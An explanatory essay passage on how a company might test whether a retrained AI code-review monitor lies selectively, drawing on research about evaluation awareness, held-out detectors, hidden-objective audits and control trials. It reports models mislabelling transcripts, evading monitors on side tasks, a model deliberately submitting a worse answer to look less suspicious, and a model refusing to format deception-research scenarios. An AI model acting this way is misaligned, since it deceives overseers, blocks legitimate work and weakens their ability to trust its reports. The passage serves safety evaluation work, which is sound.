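The simulating model in Petri can rewind a conversation and try another approach, and it often does so when the tested model refuses or suspects a test. If the researchers counted only the final attempt, they could conclude that the tested model suspected nothing when it had only stopped voicing its suspicion. They reported the final attempt, all attempts and the average separately. The invented company could make this mistake if it kept rewriting any attack the monitor called fake until the monitor stopped saying so.

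The institute also had trouble getting AI models to help with this work. Sonnet 4.5 once refused to format some scenario descriptions because the research involved deception. A company that uses AI models to write its sealed tests might get similar refusals.

### When the task itself looks like a test

A realistic environment cannot hide the fact that models rarely or never get a particular task in real use. If nobody has yet let a model choose its successor's training data, a model given that job has good reason to suspect a test, however convincing the files and messages look. Souly and colleagues think such suspicion may be partly unavoidable.

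Suspicion of being tested should cause less trouble for a monitor than for most models. A code reviewer does the same job in a test as in real use, and an attack on the company's weights looks equally dramatic whether an engineer wrote it as a test or an agent wrote it as a real attack. A monitor that reports dramatic attacks because it assumes they are tests will also report the real ones. Souly and colleagues make a similar argument about models in general. If the tasks in tests match those in deployment, suspicion that comes from the task will arise in both, and the tests remain a reasonable guide.

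The problem returns if the company tests the same weights in other roles. For example, a coding agent that finds an unguarded copy of its own weights may well suspect that it is being tested.

### Finding lies that could happen in real use

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a shorter account of the study, describes searching for failures without losing realism as a key next step. But it is hard to decide what counts as realistic. In the research proposal *Project*, Roger (2025) points out that an input can look natural and still be the product of an unfair search. Real computer logs are full of times recorded to the millisecond. A tester could try millions of such times until one combination made a model misbehave, and the result would look like any other log, even though that combination might never come up in real use.

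Fabien Roger of Anthropic would count a failure only if a similar one would probably occur in deployment. His method begins with a second model that imitates ordinary users. Each input it writes is determined by a seed, a number that fixes its random choices. If a developer expects a million inputs in deployment, the tester may search only a million seeds. A failure found there suggests that something equally bad would happen in deployment.

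Searching a million inputs one by one is slow, so Roger suggests splitting the seed. In a simple version, the tester picks one of 1,000 seeds for the first half of the input and one of 1,000 for the second half. There are still a million combinations, but the tester can read the 1,000 openings, choose the most promising one and try its 1,000 continuations, which takes only 2,000 steps. People or language models can judge which openings look promising.

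Roger wants to search for failures such as a security vulnerability that the model does not flag, which is close to what a lying monitor produces. He suggests the method could eventually generate honeypots automatically. It relies on the imitating model being accurate, and Roger admits that his assumption of perfect accuracy is somewhat unrealistic. An imitator trained on the company's ordinary code changes would probably write plenty of accidental flaws but very little sabotage. The method therefore seems better for testing whether a monitor misreports ordinary flaws than for testing what it does when another agent is attacking the company.

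### Whether different tests fail together

Besides running its sealed attacks, the company might use a lie detector, review the monitor's reasoning and test the monitor in another job, such as labelling transcripts of AI agents' work. In experimental scenarios, Anthropic has seen models mislabel such transcripts to influence what happened afterwards, which is very similar to the lie the company is worried about. As with choosing among newly trained models, using several tests helps much only if a dishonest monitor that passes one is still likely to fail another.

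*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning) recommends deciding which measures to use in training and which to save for evaluation. The essay adds that leaving a measure out of training is not a complete safeguard, because that measure may fail in the same cases as those used in training.

Retraining can also make tests fail together when they did not before, because it may weaken a test that nobody used in training.

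In one proposed experiment, researchers would take models with known hidden faults and several methods of detecting those faults, then train the models against just one method. They would measure how much rarer the faults became and how much worse the other methods became at detecting those that remained.

Both measurements are necessary. Imagine a fault that appears in 50% of cases before the training and 10% afterwards. A second detection method, which nobody used in the training, caught 80% of these cases before but only 20% afterwards. The share of cases with an undetected fault would then fall only slightly:

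before: 50% × 20% = 10%

after: 10% × 80% = 8%

A developer that looked only at how often the fault appeared would think it had removed most of the problem.

Researchers at Aether Research have run a similar experiment. In *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, they report that training against one detector sometimes weakened others that they had kept out of the training. They used one small model in one coding environment, and they caution against relying on any particular measurement. They could not have predicted which detectors would weaken, which is another reason for the company to retest any lie detector after retraining.

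The researchers also noticed that detectors usually got worse gradually, so checking them a few times during training would give an earlier warning than checking once at the end. But each check gives the developer another chance to adjust the training to suit the detector, which would defeat the purpose of keeping the detector separate.

### Trying the tests on monitors known to be dishonest

Before relying on a sealed test set, the company could deliberately train some monitors to lie selectively and see how many fail it. If 19 of 20 fail, the set probably catches most monitors of that kind. If only eight fail, a pass from the retrained monitor is much less reassuring. The company should vary how often these monitors lie, since a set that catches a monitor lying about 30% of attacks may not catch one lying about 2%.

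Developers have done similar exercises with general models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams, who were not told the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found it by examining the model's behaviour, training data and internal activity. Audits can work, but one team missed the objective, so a clean report from a single team is not proof that a model has no hidden objective.

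Anthropic has tested its own audits on deliberately misaligned models four times. In the latest exercise, the model added flaws to code only after it had been used in several separate conversations that shared a memory file. A test that always starts with an empty memory would never trigger this behavior. If the retrained monitor keeps notes between reviews, the sealed tests should include attacks that arrive after days or weeks of ordinary work.

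Anthropic considers audits better at finding misalignment that affects a model in many situations than misalignment confined to a few, because an auditor is more likely to come across the first kind. To find the second kind, it relies more on internal use and monitoring. For example, a monitor that lies only about one team's code could easily pass a general audit.

### How a misaligned model undermines its own assessment

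An assessment is least reliable when the model is misaligned and capable of deception, because such a model has a reason to make the evidence look good, including any evidence that it can't deceive. Anthropic is moderately confident that Mythos Preview could not hide misaligned goals from its audits, partly because the model is poor at keeping secrets. In one test, another AI model tried to extract a secret password over a long conversation, and none of Anthropic's recent models reliably kept it. In another test, models had to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. In cases with long written reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview.

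A model with hidden aims could deliberately do badly on these tests. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because results on the side tasks improved plausibly from one model to the next and that trend would be hard to fake. But Anthropic cannot rule it out. In one case, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good answers to an AI research task and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

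Developers can also damage the evidence by accident. A technical error let the programs that calculated rewards see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Training may have taught the model to write reasoning that looked good, and Anthropic does not know how much effect this had. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

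Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such mistakes have done limited harm so far because the models are not yet very dangerous. But it also argues that a developer planning to rely on safety evaluations as AI advances rapidly needs accurate measurements, and that Anthropic's processes are not reliable enough to provide them. Anthropic partly agrees, acknowledging in its risk report that, because of errors, its training, monitoring, evaluation and security fell short of the standard that more capable models would require.

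The invented company should therefore record everything that influenced the retraining, including which results the engineers saw. Otherwise, it may not know whether anything from its sealed set affected the retraining.

Anthropic responds to evaluation awareness mainly by watching its models during real internal use, where there is no test to recognise. The most concerning behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview was discovered during this use, not in evaluations. Anthropic accepts that ordinary use may not include the strange or extreme situations in which some misbehaviour would appear.

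In a trial like this, the retrained monitor could review real changes without the power to approve them, while people and a weaker, trusted monitor review the same changes. People would look closely at any change that the trusted monitor flags and the retrained one marks as safe. Real attacks would still be too rare for a reliable estimate of the lie rate, and a monitor that expects people to check its work during the trial might become less honest when the trial ends. The company can reduce that risk by continuing to check a random sample of approvals for as long as it uses the monitor.
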